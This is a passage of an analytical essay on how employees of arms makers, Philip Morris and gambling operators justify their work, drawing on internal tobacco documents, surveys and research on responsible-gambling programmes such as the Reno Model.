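The problem with the first claim is that engineers in every competing country can make it, each citing the others as proof. If they all act on it, the arms race continues even if none of them wants it. But countries do sometimes stop. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons, and Gusterson also cites Taiwan, Brazil and Argentina, which stopped before they had any.

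None of those countries was locked in a contest with a nuclear superpower, so a defender can fairly say they had less to lose. The claim is strongest when a rival would continue regardless and weakest when the rival is offering to stop. DeWitt thought the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev was making such an offer in the late 1980s, while the American laboratories lobbied against a test ban.

### After the invasion of Ukraine

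Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made European arms work much more respectable, and investors responded quickly. In 2021, the Swedish bank SEB had announced that its funds would stop investing in companies that earned more than 5% of their turnover from arms. After the invasion it changed course, citing a "changed position" among some of its customers, according to il manifesto. Axios' *Russia-Ukraine war creates halo effect for defense stocks* (2022) described waging war as "dirty but necessary work". That description is close to the "necessity shield" that Ashforth and Kreiner thought morally tainted trades mostly lacked.

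Investment in European defence, security and resilience technology reached a record $5.2 billion by 2024. Sifted's *How Ukraine changed defence tech* (2025) carried the headline quotation "The stigma is gone". But investment is an imperfect measure of moral approval, because governments were also buying far more weapons and profits were rising sharply.

Surveys suggest that the public changed its mind too. United24 Media's *Germans Reassess Pacifistic Views Following Russian Invasion of Ukraine, Survey Finds* reports that Germans had until recently considered it improper, even immoral, to work in weapons manufacturing or own shares in it. BriefTea's *Only 22% of under-35s say serving in the military in a crisis* reports that 56% of people in Britain wanted higher defence spending in 2026, the first majority in the four decades of the British Social Attitudes survey. This is only indirect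 evidence about the industry's reputation, because someone can want a stronger army and still dislike arms exporters.

Recruitment improved as well. In a Danish ranking of the most attractive employers for engineers, the defence company Systematic rose from 71st to 49th in 2023, according to the engineers' union IDA. European arms makers were hiring more people even as the wider job market shrank, according to nowyny.eu's *Нарощує найм на тлі скорочення ринку праці Європейський оборонпром* (2026), a Ukrainian-language news report. Engineers who need work may apply regardless of what they think of weapons, as Gusterson's Vietnam protester did. Some opposition remained. In 2025, Germany's biggest weapons maker, Rheinmetall, withdrew from an event after a handful of students objected to the presence of arms companies.

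The workers' arguments seem to have changed less than the reaction to them. One employee told IDA that nobody in the industry wants war and that she found it reassuring to contribute good systems to Denmark and NATO. IDA reports that her view had shifted, but the Swedish assembler was already talking about defending territory years before the invasion.

The argument gained support in the meantime because Ukraine was using imported weapons to resist an invader. This is a good reason to think better of a company for arming Ukraine, but not for selling weapons to a government that attacks its neighbours. A general rise in the industry's reputation still benefits both kinds of sale.

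Russian defence engineers may have changed how they justify their work. Kombarov (2025), a researcher at the Siberian Branch of the Russian Academy of Sciences, reports that they had for decades worked increasingly for the money, but that this has begun to change since the invasion of Ukraine, and design engineers have found religious meaning in their work. Engineers who make weapons for Russia can therefore feel as justified as their Ukrainian counterparts.

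## What do tobacco companies' internal documents show?

Researchers can read American tobacco companies' internal files because lawsuits over smoking forced the companies to release more than 14 million documents. The University of California, San Francisco keeps them in a searchable public archive. Much of the research on employees concerns Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, which in the 1990s also owned Kraft Foods and Miller Brewing.

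The archive is a good record of what Philip Morris told its staff, since it holds speeches, newsletters, training notes and recruiters' scripts. It is a poorer record of what the staff believed, because their opinions mostly survive in summaries that managers and consultants wrote for other managers, and factory workers' conversations in the canteen were not written down.

The writers also had reason to be careful. In 1988, newspapers quoted internal papers from a lawsuit by the smoker Rose Cipollone. According to SourceWatch's *Employee morale at Philip Morris*, a public relations firm drafted a message assuring staff that the company had "nothing to fear from our history". *The Big Why* (McDaniel and Malone, 2012) reports that by 2000 a company lawyer was reviewing every document produced by an internal task force on responsibility.

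*What Is Our Story?* (McDaniel and Malone, 2015) is the main study of how the company explained itself to employees. It draws on 200 documents, most of them from 1999 to 2002. McDaniel and Malone warn that companies may have destroyed or concealed some documents and that the courts never obtained others. They also want governments to end the cigarette business, so their interpretations need more checking than their quotations.

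### Answers for business-school recruits

On 16 November 1993, a Philip Morris manager sent colleagues a memo with confidential answers to questions that MBA students often asked (Suter (1993), in *Q&A for Recruiting*). The answers in the file were probably written after the memo. They name Jim Morgan as the company's president, but the Roanoke Times still called William Campbell the president nine days before the memo. They also mention Action Against Access, a programme against sales to minors that began in June 1995, according to Multinational Monitor (1996).

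The table sets out the main answers and the technique that each one uses.

| Subject | What recruiters were to say | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| Working for a company whose product carries health risks | It isn't for everyone, but the people are terrific and the career is rewarding | Refocusing |
| The health risks | Smoking has "certain risks", so it is an adult decision, like many others in life | Reframing by neutralizing |
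| Addiction | More than 40 million people have quit, and in a loose sense chocolate, television and exercise are addictive too | Recalibrating |
| Outside hostility | Adversity has created a strong team spirit | Reframing by infusing |
| Criticism at social occasions | It is rarely serious, because most people understand that the company is a fantastic employer | None, since the answer mostly denies the stigma |
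| A rival's cartoon advertisements | Without them, the anti-smoking movement would find something else to attack | Condemning critics |
| The government's finding that second-hand smoke is dangerous | It was propaganda | Condemning critics |
| Job security | The company has always adapted and done better than before | Refocusing |

The strongest answer is that smokers are adults making an informed choice. They mainly risk their own health, and most people think adults may take such risks. The Swedish assembler also left responsibility to the customer, but a gun usually harms someone other than its buyer.

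The argument works only if smokers know the danger, can stop, and were adults when they started. The same script undermines the first condition by calling the health effects of smoking "alleged". The last condition conflicts with a 1981 Philip Morris report, reproduced in OxySuisse's *Key tobacco industry documents related to youth smoking*, which said that the overwhelming majority of smokers begin in their teens and called the teenager "tomorrow's potential regular customer".

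The industry understood that addiction undermined its claim that smokers choose freely. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* (Elias, Hendlin and Ling, 2018) quotes a memo in which the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, warned that companies "can't defend smoking as 'free choice' if the person was 'addicted'". *It doesn't seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes* (McDaniel, Lown and Malone, 2017) reports that in 2002 a Philip Morris team acknowledged that nearly 70% of the company's customers wanted to quit.

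This explains why recruiters needed the comparison with chocolate. It broadens the meaning of "addictive" to include harmless pleasures, so the word no longer sounds like a criticism. But chocolate rarely kills people who can't give it up. The argument that people had quit smoking is just as weak. When executives used it before Congress in 1994, a drug expert replied in the Los Angeles Times' *Conclusive Evidence That Tobacco Causes Revenue* that 17 million people had given up cocaine, which is still addictive.

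Philip Morris made a more serious argument internally. In a 1996 position paper, the company noted that some people smoke socially for years without becoming addicted, and that replacing the nicotine often fails to help smokers quit. It concluded that calling nicotine addictive might be good for public health but was not good science. An internal presentation that began circulating in 1997 argued that nicotine played a significant part in smoking but was not the only cause. Elias and colleagues point out that most addiction researchers now agree that surroundings and habits matter at least as much as nicotine. But this means that smoking is hard to give up for several reasons, which does not support the claim that smokers choose freely.

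The line about team spirit presents the stigma itself as valuable, because it credits outsiders' attacks with bringing colleagues together. Ashforth and Kreiner would expect this in a morally tainted trade. The script also claimed that morale was very high, but in a 1998 company survey, employees rated it 2.3 out of 5. Morale may have fallen in the meantime, since dozens of states had sued the industry, but a recruiter's script is not evidence that it had ever been high.

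The script did tell students who were uncomfortable with tobacco not to take the job. This resembles the frank previews that animal control agencies gave, but those previews revealed more because applicants who watched a euthanasia saw the worst of the work. The MBA students heard only that a risk existed, though the advice would still have turned away some of the people most likely to object.

### "Who would you want handling the tobacco industry?"

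A Philip Morris recruiter used a different argument at Syracuse University in about 2000. In the transcript, the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Philip Morris at Syracuse* (2025), he described playing golf with a doctor who fell silent for two or three holes after learning what the recruiter did for a living. The doctor later asked why such a good guy worked for a cigarette company. The recruiter asked whether he would rather have felons or good citizens running the industry.

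This infuses the job with value by turning the danger of the product into a reason for decent people to join. People at AI companies make a similar argument about their own technology. The argument is good for someone who can change what the company does, but the students were applying to be territory sales managers, who had little say over the product. The recruiter's own example of responsibility was that he had just refused to give a shop a sign with a Marlboro logo, and he explained that the industry's legal settlement with the states required him to refuse.

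Much of the talk was refocusing. He spoke of the company car, the dental plan, the outrageous parties and a profit-sharing scheme worth up to 15% of salary, and said that your coworkers are your friends. If an employee drove safely for five years, the company would also give $500 to a charity of their choice. It would do so without mentioning Philip Morris "if it bothers you", so someone there evidently expected that the association might bother some employees.

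Recruitment was difficult but possible. In John A. Byrne's cover story for *Business Week* (1999), Michael Szymanczyk, who ran the American tobacco business, said that 47% of people offered jobs that year had accepted, the best result he could remember. He and other executives courted candidates at small dinners instead of big campus drives. Szymanczyk had hesitated to join until a mentor told him that tough businesses need the best people.

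### Executives who rejected the accusation

The writer Roger Rosenblatt reported in the New York Times Magazine (1994) that tobacco executives "squarely face the accusation of accountability, and reject it", rather than being in denial as outsiders often suppose. They pointed out that cigarettes were legal, and that the government that printed health warnings on the packs also subsidized tobacco farmers. They said they were promoting freedom of choice.

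The point about subsidies resembles what Hughes's dirty workers could say in reply to their critics, that the critics wanted the job done. The subsidies do show that the government was inconsistent, but official support doesn't prove that a trade is harmless, just as Sweden's export rules didn't.

Other executives gave similar answers. A lawyer asked Campbell under oath whether his conscience was clear, and Campbell replied that he sold "a legal product in a legal way". Byrne found that almost everyone at Philip Morris had been asked how they could work for a company that kills people. The head of Kraft answered that society might restrict hot dogs next. Philip Morris's chief lawyer compared smoking with hang-gliding. John Bowlin, who ran the brewery, told a reporter that he did not accept the premise, but said he didn't want his sons to smoke because it was unhealthy.

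Rosenblatt's contrast between denial and rejection is too sharp, because executives also disputed the facts. In 1994, seven chief executives told Congress that nicotine was not addictive. In 1997, Morgan and three others swore that smoking cannot kill (The Seattle Times, *Tobacco Executives Swear Cigarettes Are Not Deadly*, 1997). Someone who thinks the harm is unproven has much less to answer for. But sworn testimony is poor evidence of private belief when an admission could cost the witness's company billions of dollars.

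The industry kept arguing that smoking is a choice after the denials stopped. A vice president of Philip Morris Europe later admitted that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer, but said of smokers in the same statement, "We should not be responsible for their choices" (quoted by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids). According to the Tobacco Institute's memo, addiction would defeat this argument in court, but the argument held up much better as a way of living with the job.

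### A new story for the staff

In the early and mid-1990s, according to McDaniel and Malone, Philip Morris told its employees a story about winning. Its chief executive, Geoffrey Bible, said that if you are right and you fight, you win. By 1998 the company was losing too much in court and in public opinion for that story to be convincing. It decided to present itself as responsible, and wanted employees to believe the new story first so they could repeat it to others.

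Consultants first held focus groups and interviews with 401 employees from across the company, including some who worked in food or beer. The employees respected Bible but rated senior management low on trustworthiness. They considered honesty and social responsibility important, but not especially typical of the company.

A survey of the American tobacco business followed in 1998. Employees rated statements from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("absolutely"). Senior management counted a score of 3.8 or more as a strength and 3.2 or less as a weakness.

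| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| The company is socially responsible | 3.8 |
| The company is ethical | 3.7 |
| The company is honest | 3.4 |
| Senior management is trustworthy | 3.2 |
| Employees can believe what senior managers tell them | 2.8 |
| Morale is good | 2.3 |

McDaniel and Malone write that these employees saw the company as strong in responsibility, ethics and honesty, but only responsibility met management's own standard for a strength. Still, the employees thought fairly well of the company's ethics at a time when much of the country despised it, which is the pattern Ashforth and Kreiner set out to explain. The low morale score suggests that employees were not simply flattering the company, and that workers can believe their employer is responsible and still be unhappy there.

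In 1999, Philip Morris launched a programme called "Philip Morris in the 21st Century". Its official story described employees as parents, neighbours, friends and involved citizens, and listed the company's gifts to the arts, disaster relief and victims of domestic violence. Most of this is refocusing, since it hardly mentions cigarettes. A presenter at a staff workshop was more direct, calling the story the "philosophical basis" on which a company could make and sell a dangerous product responsibly.

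Reconciling the new story with the old one was harder. The company had told employees in a 1979 manual that statistics could not prove that smoking causes disease, but in 2000 it publicly accepted that smoking does. Managers explained that the company had once concentrated on the little that was not known about smoking and disease, and now accepted that what was known was enough. McDaniel and Malone call this explanation false, because the company had recognized the danger for 50 years. Elias and colleagues likewise attribute the company's change of position on addiction to lawsuits and public pressure, not new science.

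Managers also blamed a "bunker mentality" that had kept the company silent while critics defined it, though an executive had denied to journalists in 1991 and 1996 that this mentality existed. Blaming reticence understated the company's fault, because it had spent those years lobbying, suing and disputing the science.

### Why some employees resisted and others went too far

Steve Parrish, the head of corporate affairs, expected some employees to see the new story as surrender and others to wait for it to pass. After a year, he reported that most people surveyed still did not think managers and employees had fully accepted it. Most employees in focus groups disliked a planned advertisement warning that light cigarettes were no safer than regular ones. One asked, "Why are you trying to get rid of our customers?" The company ran the advertisement largely unchanged.

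In 2002, senior employees told a consultant that hourly workers in particular had doubts, and that some feared successful youth programmes would put the company out of business. That fear was reasonable, given the 1981 report's statements about teenagers.

Wounded pride probably mattered as well as money. An employee who had spent years telling her neighbours that the link with cancer was unproven now worked for a company that agreed with the neighbours. Managers had given her that defence and then withdrawn it without explaining the company's change of position. In 2001 an internal task force asked for such an explanation with the question "What is our story?", which McDaniel and Malone used as their title.

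Other employees took the story more seriously than management wanted. The youth smoking prevention department, founded in 1998, invited staff to submit ideas and offered $250 and a plaque for any it used. From 1999 to 2002, it received 180 to 240 ideas and gave three awards. The winners suggested sponsoring a television documentary on raising resilient children, advertising a life-skills curriculum in *Education Week*, and sending materials to religious organizations.

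The rejected ideas included several that anti-smoking campaigners also wanted. Employees proposed that the company support a national minimum smoking age of 21, which Congress adopted in 2019. They also proposed fines for shops that sold to minors, and a commercial in which a child offered a cigarette foresees himself on an oxygen tank. One employee suggested that the company stop making cigarettes and shut its plants.

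The department dismissed most of the ideas as "currently out of scope", and McDaniel and Malone could not find out why. Some deserved rejection, such as a plan to publish the names of young people who had lost a scholarship by smoking. The proposal to close the plants may have been a joke or a protest. But none of the winning ideas would have meant making cigarettes harder to buy or criticizing the people who sold them.

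The employees who resisted and those who sent in radical ideas both assumed that a company that wanted to stop teenagers smoking would end up selling fewer cigarettes. Management needed the staff to believe in responsibility without drawing that conclusion.

McDaniel and Malone conclude that the story clearly reassured employees. Their own evidence mostly suggests that it did not, and they concede elsewhere that the outcome is unclear because they found no later documents on the subject.

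### "Why do we exist?"

The task force that asked for a better story was made up of 23 senior employees and outside consultants. *The Big Why* describes its nine months of meetings, which began in October 2000. Szymanczyk told the task force to work out how the company could provide social value on a large scale, and members were soon asking what the company was for. A senior manager said that nobody except the smoker saw any social value in the product, and that even smokers might not see any.

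Members discussed the pleasure of smoking, but one said something about the word "pleasure" gave them pause. They also considered apologizing for the past. A draft statement of principles in April 2001 included a promise to "provide benefits for future generations". After comments from employees and senior management, the version sent to all staff that October omitted this promise and referred to providing returns to the company's shareholder.

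Most dirty workers can claim that society needs them. Here, well-paid people with official encouragement spent most of a year looking for such a claim and could not agree on one. Their failure illustrates core stigma from inside the company, and it is evidence that at least some executives found their existing justifications inadequate.

The company settled instead on "societal alignment", which it defined as programmes "to meet society's expectations of a responsible tobacco company". This definition makes public expectations the standard of judgement, so a company can succeed while its product goes on killing people, as long as the public expects no better. It also presupposes that a tobacco company can be responsible, which the company's strongest critics deny.

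Before societal alignment, the company had a less friendly plan called Project Sunrise, a long-term effort begun in 1995 to make the company and smoking socially acceptable again. McDaniel, Smith and Malone described it in a 2006 article as an attempt to divide the anti-smoking movement by befriending its moderates and isolating the rest. Employees who heard about working constructively with critics may not have known about this plan.

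The company found alignment hard to explain when it offered to help smokers quit. McDaniel and colleagues found that it drafted six explanations of why a cigarette maker would do this and tested them on focus groups. One began with the admission that the offer "doesn't seem to make sense". Several were based on society's expectations, and others only on the company's skill at communicating with smokers. The team in charge did not settle on any of them. The resulting programme, QuitAssist, was cheaper and more limited than the alternatives, and independent research indicates that it does not work well.

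Szymanczyk gave a plainer reason in court in 2005, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Philip Morris CEO Testifies That Company Has Changed*. He said the company had determined that having society see it as responsible was "the best way to build value in the business". Reforms made for commercial reasons can still do good, as when a shop that fears a fine checks customers' ages and turns children away. But a commercial motive suggests that a company will drop reforms when they begin to reduce its sales.

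### Moral disengagement in four industries

Other industries used these arguments too. The psychologist Albert Bandura coined the term "moral disengagement" for the mental steps people use to avoid blaming themselves for harm they contribute to. In *Moral disengagement in the corporate world*, White, Bandura and Bero (2009) looked for these steps in internal documents and public statements about research. The material came from the tobacco, lead and vinyl chloride industries, and from industries whose dust causes the lung disease silicosis.

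They coded the texts for the modes in Bandura's theory. These include giving the harmful activity a worthy purpose, using sanitized language, shifting or spreading responsibility, disputing the harm, comparing it with something worse, and blaming critics or victims. Each industry used all but one of the modes.

Several of these overlap with taint management. Claiming a worthy purpose is what Ashforth and Kreiner call infusing, and saying "adults choose to smoke" shifts responsibility to the smoker. In Ashforth and Kreiner's theory, workers talk this way to defend themselves against outsiders, while in Bandura's they do it to defend themselves against their own consciences. An executive could use the same words for either purpose, or only to protect the company from a lawsuit.

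The study is therefore good evidence that the arguments were common in these industries, but weak evidence that they kept anyone from feeling guilty. White and colleagues also chose only industries whose products or processes harm health. Without a harmless industry for comparison, we can't tell how much of this language is specific to people with something to excuse. A vaccine manufacturer facing false accusations would also, justifiably, dispute the harm and criticize its critics.

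### The smoke-free message

Philip Morris International, which separated from the American company in 2008, now answers the question that the task force could not. It tells investors, governments and job applicants that it is working towards a smoke-free future, in which its customers will use heated tobacco, vapes or nicotine pouches instead of cigarettes.

This gives an employee a much better justification than a list of charitable donations, because it concerns the product. The harm-reduction argument is that smokers become dependent on nicotine but mostly die from the smoke. A smoker who would otherwise have continued will probably live longer if he switches completely to a product that doesn't burn. A chemist who makes that product more appealing to smokers could therefore save more lives inside a tobacco company than outside it.

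Long before the current slogan, William Farone, a former top scientist at Philip Morris, argued in *Reengineering the Cigarette* (Schwartz, 1999) that safer smoking was the way to end the tobacco wars. Regulators have accepted part of this argument. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration authorized the sale of Philip Morris International's Zyn nicotine pouches, after judging that the benefit to adults who smoke outweighed the risk to young people.

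Critics mostly object to Philip Morris International's motives and record. *Heated tobacco products* (2018) describes an internal plan from 2014 to support the company's cigarette business as well as its new products, and to establish the company as a "trusted and indispensable partner" in public health. When the company promised nearly $1 billion to a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, the public health schools at Harvard and Johns Hopkins were among those that refused its money, according to the Robert Stempel College of Public Health and Social Work (2018). The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *The Boy Who Cried Vape* (2024) reports that in 1982 the scientific director of the industry's research council was still telling Congress that lung cancer was a biological mystery.

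Elias and colleagues object more specifically that the company, by stressing that nicotine drives addiction, makes other sources of nicotine look like the obvious remedy. Its own scientists gave equal weight to social and psychological causes, which include cigarette advertising. Elias and colleagues argue that the company could reduce smoking if it advertised less and stopped fighting tobacco laws in court. *Association between tobacco company corporate social responsibility claims, support for the company* (2026), a study of Brazilians, adds that large tobacco companies have used claims of responsibility to weaken and delay such laws.

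The record is a good reason to want independent evidence, but it can't show that a nicotine pouch is as dangerous as a cigarette. The important questions are whether smokers switch completely and whether people who never smoked take up the new products. *Identifying misleading corporate narratives* (2022) objected that more than 80% of the company's revenue still came from cigarettes and other products that burn. By 2025, the company was reporting that smoke-free products brought in about two-fifths of its revenue, which is a real shift, though most revenue still came from products that burn.

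Little is known about how employees take the message, because few internal papers like the 1998 survey are available for recent years. Some employees should have better reason than others to take comfort in it. The chemist can point to what she makes, while a colleague who sells Marlboro can say only that his sales pay for her research. He could use that justification for as long as people bought cigarettes.

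## Do responsible-gambling programmes reduce harm, or mainly change how the job feels?

Casinos and betting companies, like cigarette makers, sell a product that seriously harms some customers. Many run responsible-gambling programmes, much as Philip Morris ran a department to prevent youth smoking. The stated purpose of these programmes is to protect gamblers, but they also give a card dealer an answer when friends ask how she can work there. Evidence that a programme comforts staff doesn't rule out that it also protects gamblers.

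### What the programmes contain

Most programmes use similar tools. Staff learn to notice signs of trouble, such as crying, long sessions without a break and repeated trips to the cash machine. Players receive information about how the games work and where to get help. Gambling websites often let customers limit their time or spending and show them how much they have used, according to *Predicting self-exclusion among online gamblers*. Under self-exclusion, gamblers ask a venue or website to turn them away. Staff can also refer a customer to a counsellor.

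MGM Resorts, an American casino company, adopted a programme called GameSense in 2017. *Examining the relationship between casino employee gambling involvement, demographic characteristics* (Xu, Kraus and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with ordinary training, which teaches staff once a year to recognize problem gambling. GameSense encourages staff to start friendly conversations with customers about their gambling habits. Employees with the most training become "GameSense Advisors", who explain the games, help customers individually and sometimes put them in touch with treatment services. At the Crown casino in Melbourne, documents listed as exhibits by the Victorian Royal Commission (2021) include a job description for a psychologist and a contract with a group called Chaplains Without Borders.

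### The Reno Model

Much of the thinking behind these programmes comes from the Reno Model. *A science-based framework for responsible gambling* (Blaszczynski, Ladouceur and Shaffer, 2004) proposed it as a shared framework for the industry, governments and health services. The model is based on informed choice, meaning that individuals decide whether to gamble but can only decide sensibly if they know how the games work and what might happen to them.

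Hancock and Smith (2017), in *Critiquing the Reno Model I-IV International Influence on Regulators and Governments (2004–2015)*, list the model's other assumptions: gambling is a legal form of entertainment, it harms a small number of players, and its social benefits exceed its costs. Under the model, protective measures should mainly target people at high risk, and their designers should check that the measures don't spoil everyone else's enjoyment.

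In 2011, the same three researchers and several others set out minimum measures: public education, staff training, information about treatment, age limits, self-exclusion, ethical advertising, and changes to game features that might encourage excessive gambling. Operators must not mislead or exploit customers. Once players have the facts, they "assume the burden of gambling responsibly".

Under the model, staff have the fairly modest job of informing customers and helping those who ask. Blaszczynski and others have warned against expecting them to diagnose gamblers, according to *Much Ado About Nothing* (Riley, Lawn and colleagues, 2023), a review of 49 articles on the staff of casinos and other venues with gambling machines. Some governments nevertheless require staff to identify customers in trouble.

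### How casino workers see their jobs

Lai, Chan and Lam (2013), in *Defining who you are not*, studied 152 casino dealers in Macau. The more morally dirty the dealers thought their work was, the more they defined themselves against (disidentified with) both the occupation and the casino. Both kinds of disidentification were associated with a stronger intention to quit. This association was weaker for the occupation where the job had higher status, and weaker for the casino where dealers felt that it supported them.

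A responsible-gambling programme might count as support for dealers if managers back those who tell a customer to take a break. But a programme that looks after customers doesn't necessarily look after staff, and Lai and colleagues did not test such programmes. The dealers' answers also can't show whether they saw the work as dirty before they wanted to leave, since wanting to leave may make someone more willing to call the work dirty.

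Many casino workers who want to leave stay anyway. GGB News reports a survey of 391 workers at six Macau casinos in which nearly 40% were dissatisfied and wanted to quit. A casino worker and labour campaigner replied that he heard such complaints all the time and asked, "But how many people really quit?" Pay is one reason to stay. In Macau Business' *14 months, please!*, a middle-aged dealer with a junior high school education says any other job would hardly pay 60% as much.

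American dealers report stigma too, although casino gambling has been legal in Nevada since 1931. Leclaire (2022), in *Occupational Moral Stigma in the Gambling Industry*, surveyed 406 dealers across four studies and found that the moral stigma of gambling extended to them. This stigma was associated with burnout and "production deviance" (deliberately working slowly or badly).

Staff who watch for harm have a further problem, because their employer also wants them to keep customers playing. Riley, Orlowski and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the business versus care paradox in gambling venues*, held a focus group with ten South Australian venue staff. The staff spoke openly about this conflict only after about 15 minutes of small talk and long silences. One woman said that if she removed a big gambler, her superior would ask, "what are you doing, you're ruining our income". Another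 asked when being a private investigator had become part of her job. A counsellor who knew such staff said they coped by "turning a blind eye".

Gamblers noticed the conflict as well, and many thought offers of help from staff were hypocritical. One exception was a woman who said an employee had kept an eye on her and slowly got to know her, until she confided in the employee and then called for help. She said it had changed her life.

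The superior's worry about income was realistic. Riley and colleagues cite an estimate that problem gamblers contribute 40% of the money put into Australian gambling machines. A programme that cured them all would cost the industry a large part of its revenue.

### Care, a small minority, or safe entertainment

A programme could make the job feel better in three ways. Staff might refocus on the care they give, recalibrate by thinking of harm as the problem of a small minority, or reframe gambling as entertainment that they provide safely. They could take the last two ideas almost directly from the assumptions of the Reno Model.

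These accounts are hard to tell apart by listening to staff, because one employee can easily give all of them in a single conversation. We would learn more from seeing which facts disturb that employee.

| Technique | What a worker might say | What should unsettle her |
|---|---|---|
| Refocusing | "Last month I helped a man find a counsellor." | Learning that staff hardly ever refer anyone |
| Recalibrating | "Only a few of our customers have a problem." | Learning how much of the takings comes from those few |
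| Reframing | "People come for a night out, and we keep it safe." | Learning that most customers never use the safety tools, or that the tools don't work |

Researchers could give each fact to a randomly chosen group of staff and measure whether their opinion of the job changes. They could also introduce a programme at some venues before others, and ask staff at all the venues how many customers they think gambling harms, both before and after the first venues start. If the programme works by recalibrating, staff estimates should fall at the venues that have started it, whether or not the number of customers harmed has fallen.

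The surveys so far are less specific. Xu and colleagues analysed responses from 814 MGM employees to a survey in early 2020. About 28,000 employees were invited, and about 4% took part. On a scale from 1 to 5, the employees in the analysis rated GameSense 3.92 on average. Casino-floor staff gave it 4.14, office and other back-of-house staff 3.75, and security and surveillance staff 3.71.

Xu and colleagues suggest that employees who deal with gamblers like the programme more because they have more good encounters with them. The low rating from security staff counts against this explanation, since they also deal with gamblers, though perhaps mostly when something has gone wrong. The questions covered topics such as whether the course had taught employees about problem gambling, and employees can find a course useful without feeling better about the casino. Those who liked the programme may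 also have been more willing to answer.

Floor staff may also find it hard to believe that harm is rare. "I think we're surrounded by problem gamblers," said one of the South Australians. But her group could still make the harm look smaller by judging customers on what they could afford. They had all written reports about a doctor who gambled after her night shifts, but they believed her when she said she had enough money.

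Riley and colleagues' review contains some evidence that the programmes comfort staff. In one study, casino employees who expected effective responsible-gambling measures were more satisfied with their jobs and more committed to their employer. In another, staff who saw more customers with signs of a gambling problem and found it hard to respond were less satisfied. A programme may therefore reassure staff who only know that it exists while adding to the stress of those who have to carry it out. A safety team at an AI company might reassure other staff in the same way.

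### Which tools reduce harm

The evidence for intervention by staff is poor. When researchers in South Australia compared employees' judgements with gamblers' own answers, staff had identified only 36% of the customers with problems and had wrongly suspected some others. Identification also rarely leads to help. In a German survey of 512 gamblers in treatment, almost half felt that staff had noticed their heavy losses, but only 1% said an employee had approached them and referred them to a support service. In another study, staff said management forbade them to approach customers they were worried about.

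Riley and colleagues conclude that staff mostly observe, write reports and talk to one another, and that this activity can give the impression that enough is happening. A programme could therefore comfort employees without helping gamblers, because an employee who has filed a report may sincerely feel that she has done something, even if nobody acts on it.

Training has clearer effects on staff than on customers. An earlier review of 17 studies found that courses improved employees' knowledge and confidence. But most of the studies lacked comparison groups or measurements taken before the training, so they couldn't show whether gamblers came to less harm.

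Researchers have studied self-exclusion more than any other tool. *Qualitative Experience of Self-Exclusion Programs*, a review of interview studies, found that people generally regard it as effective despite many obstacles. But *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* found that excluded gamblers often return and that staff often fail to notice. The South Australian staff complained that a barred customer could walk to the next pub. People who exclude themselves have also decided to gamble less, so they might have cut down without the scheme.

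Spending limits seem to help some of the people who set them, but few people set them. *Strategies to customize responsible gambling messages* reports that 1,600 of 200,000 active customers of one Australian site (0.8%) used its deposit limit. In British Columbia, about 5% of people at moderate or high risk had joined the self-exclusion scheme. However well these tools work for the people who use them, they can do little about the harm to everyone else.

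Tools that customers don't have to request look more promising. *Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators* reviews research based on gambling companies' own records. After a compulsory 60-minute break, customers gambled less on the same day. Pop-up messages led more of them to end a session early, and personal feedback, such as a comparison of their spending with a limit, was associated with less gambling afterwards. But these records usually cover one company, so they wouldn't show whether a customer spent the break gambling on a competitor's site.

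The effect of information depends on when and where people read it. Some of the South Australian gamblers said they had ignored the leaflets in the gaming room but read the notices in the toilets, where they were away from the machines and could think. This lends a little support to informed choice, but it is a stronger reason not to assume that a leaflet beside the machine has informed anyone.

The Reno researchers have acknowledged that the evidence is weak. *Responsible gambling* (Ladouceur, Shaffer and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 29 studies from real gambling environments and called the evidence that the tools work "very limited". Only six of the studies were rigorous enough to interpret with confidence, according to *Analyzing Consumer Protection for Gamblers Across Different Online Gambling Operators*.

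### The dispute over the Reno Model

Hancock and Smith, who say they are not against gambling, object that the model makes gamblers responsible for harm that machines, venues and marketing help cause. A player can know the odds and still lose control, because fast machines put some people into a state gamblers call "the zone". They also argue that repeated calls for more research have delayed measures such as lower maximum bets, shorter opening hours and the removal of cash machines, and they compare this to tobacco companies' tactics.

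They also point out that a research centre Shaffer led received about $7 million from the gambling industry between 1996 and 2009. The centre passed part of this money on to other researchers.

The three Reno researchers replied in the same journal that year. They repeated one of their main points in *Gambling Control and Public Health* (Shaffer, Blaszczynski and Ladouceur, 2020) when they answered similar criticism from the *Lancet*. In their model, governments have final responsibility for consumer protection laws, and the industry must carry out measures to minimize harm. Only the individual can decide to gamble, but the model doesn't make her solely responsible for what follows. They agreed that good information is necessary but not sufficient for an informed choice.

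The critics overstated their case on this point, since the minimum measures that Hancock and Smith themselves list include changing features of games that might encourage excessive gambling. Their stronger criticism is that the model gives no firm guidance on the most hazardous machines. An operator can print leaflets and train staff, leave the machines unchanged and still say that it follows the model.

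The Reno researchers also argued that about 0.6% of Americans have a gambling disorder, roughly the same share as in the 1970s despite a huge expansion of gambling, and that most of these people had earlier mental health problems. This is good evidence that more gambling doesn't automatically mean more addiction. It doesn't show that a machine is safe for someone already vulnerable, and it leaves out people who are harmed by their losses but don't have a disorder.

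That figure is also consistent with the estimate that problem gamblers supply 40% of the money in Australian machines. The countries and definitions differ, but the gap is mainly because one figure counts people and the other counts money, and people with a gambling problem tend to lose far more than others. Saying that "only a small minority" have a problem can therefore be true and still mislead people about how much of the business's money comes from that minority.

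Shaffer and colleagues accused critics of letting moral dislike of gambling override the evidence. In the same article, they disclosed funding or fees from several gambling companies, including DraftKings and Las Vegas Sands, but declared no conflict of interest. That is a reason to check their claims carefully, though readers can verify the figures on gambling disorder independently. Delfabbro and King, in *Blame It on Reno*, were partly persuaded by the critics and agreed that policy had concentrated on gamblers' behaviour more than on the industry's products and practices.

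### Duties on operators

In their response to the commentaries, Hancock and Smith proposed giving operators a duty of care towards customers, with independent regulation and research. Some countries already imposed strict duties on operators. Swiss casinos must investigate signs of problem gambling and ban people they believe are gambling beyond their means. The ban applies to every casino in the country.

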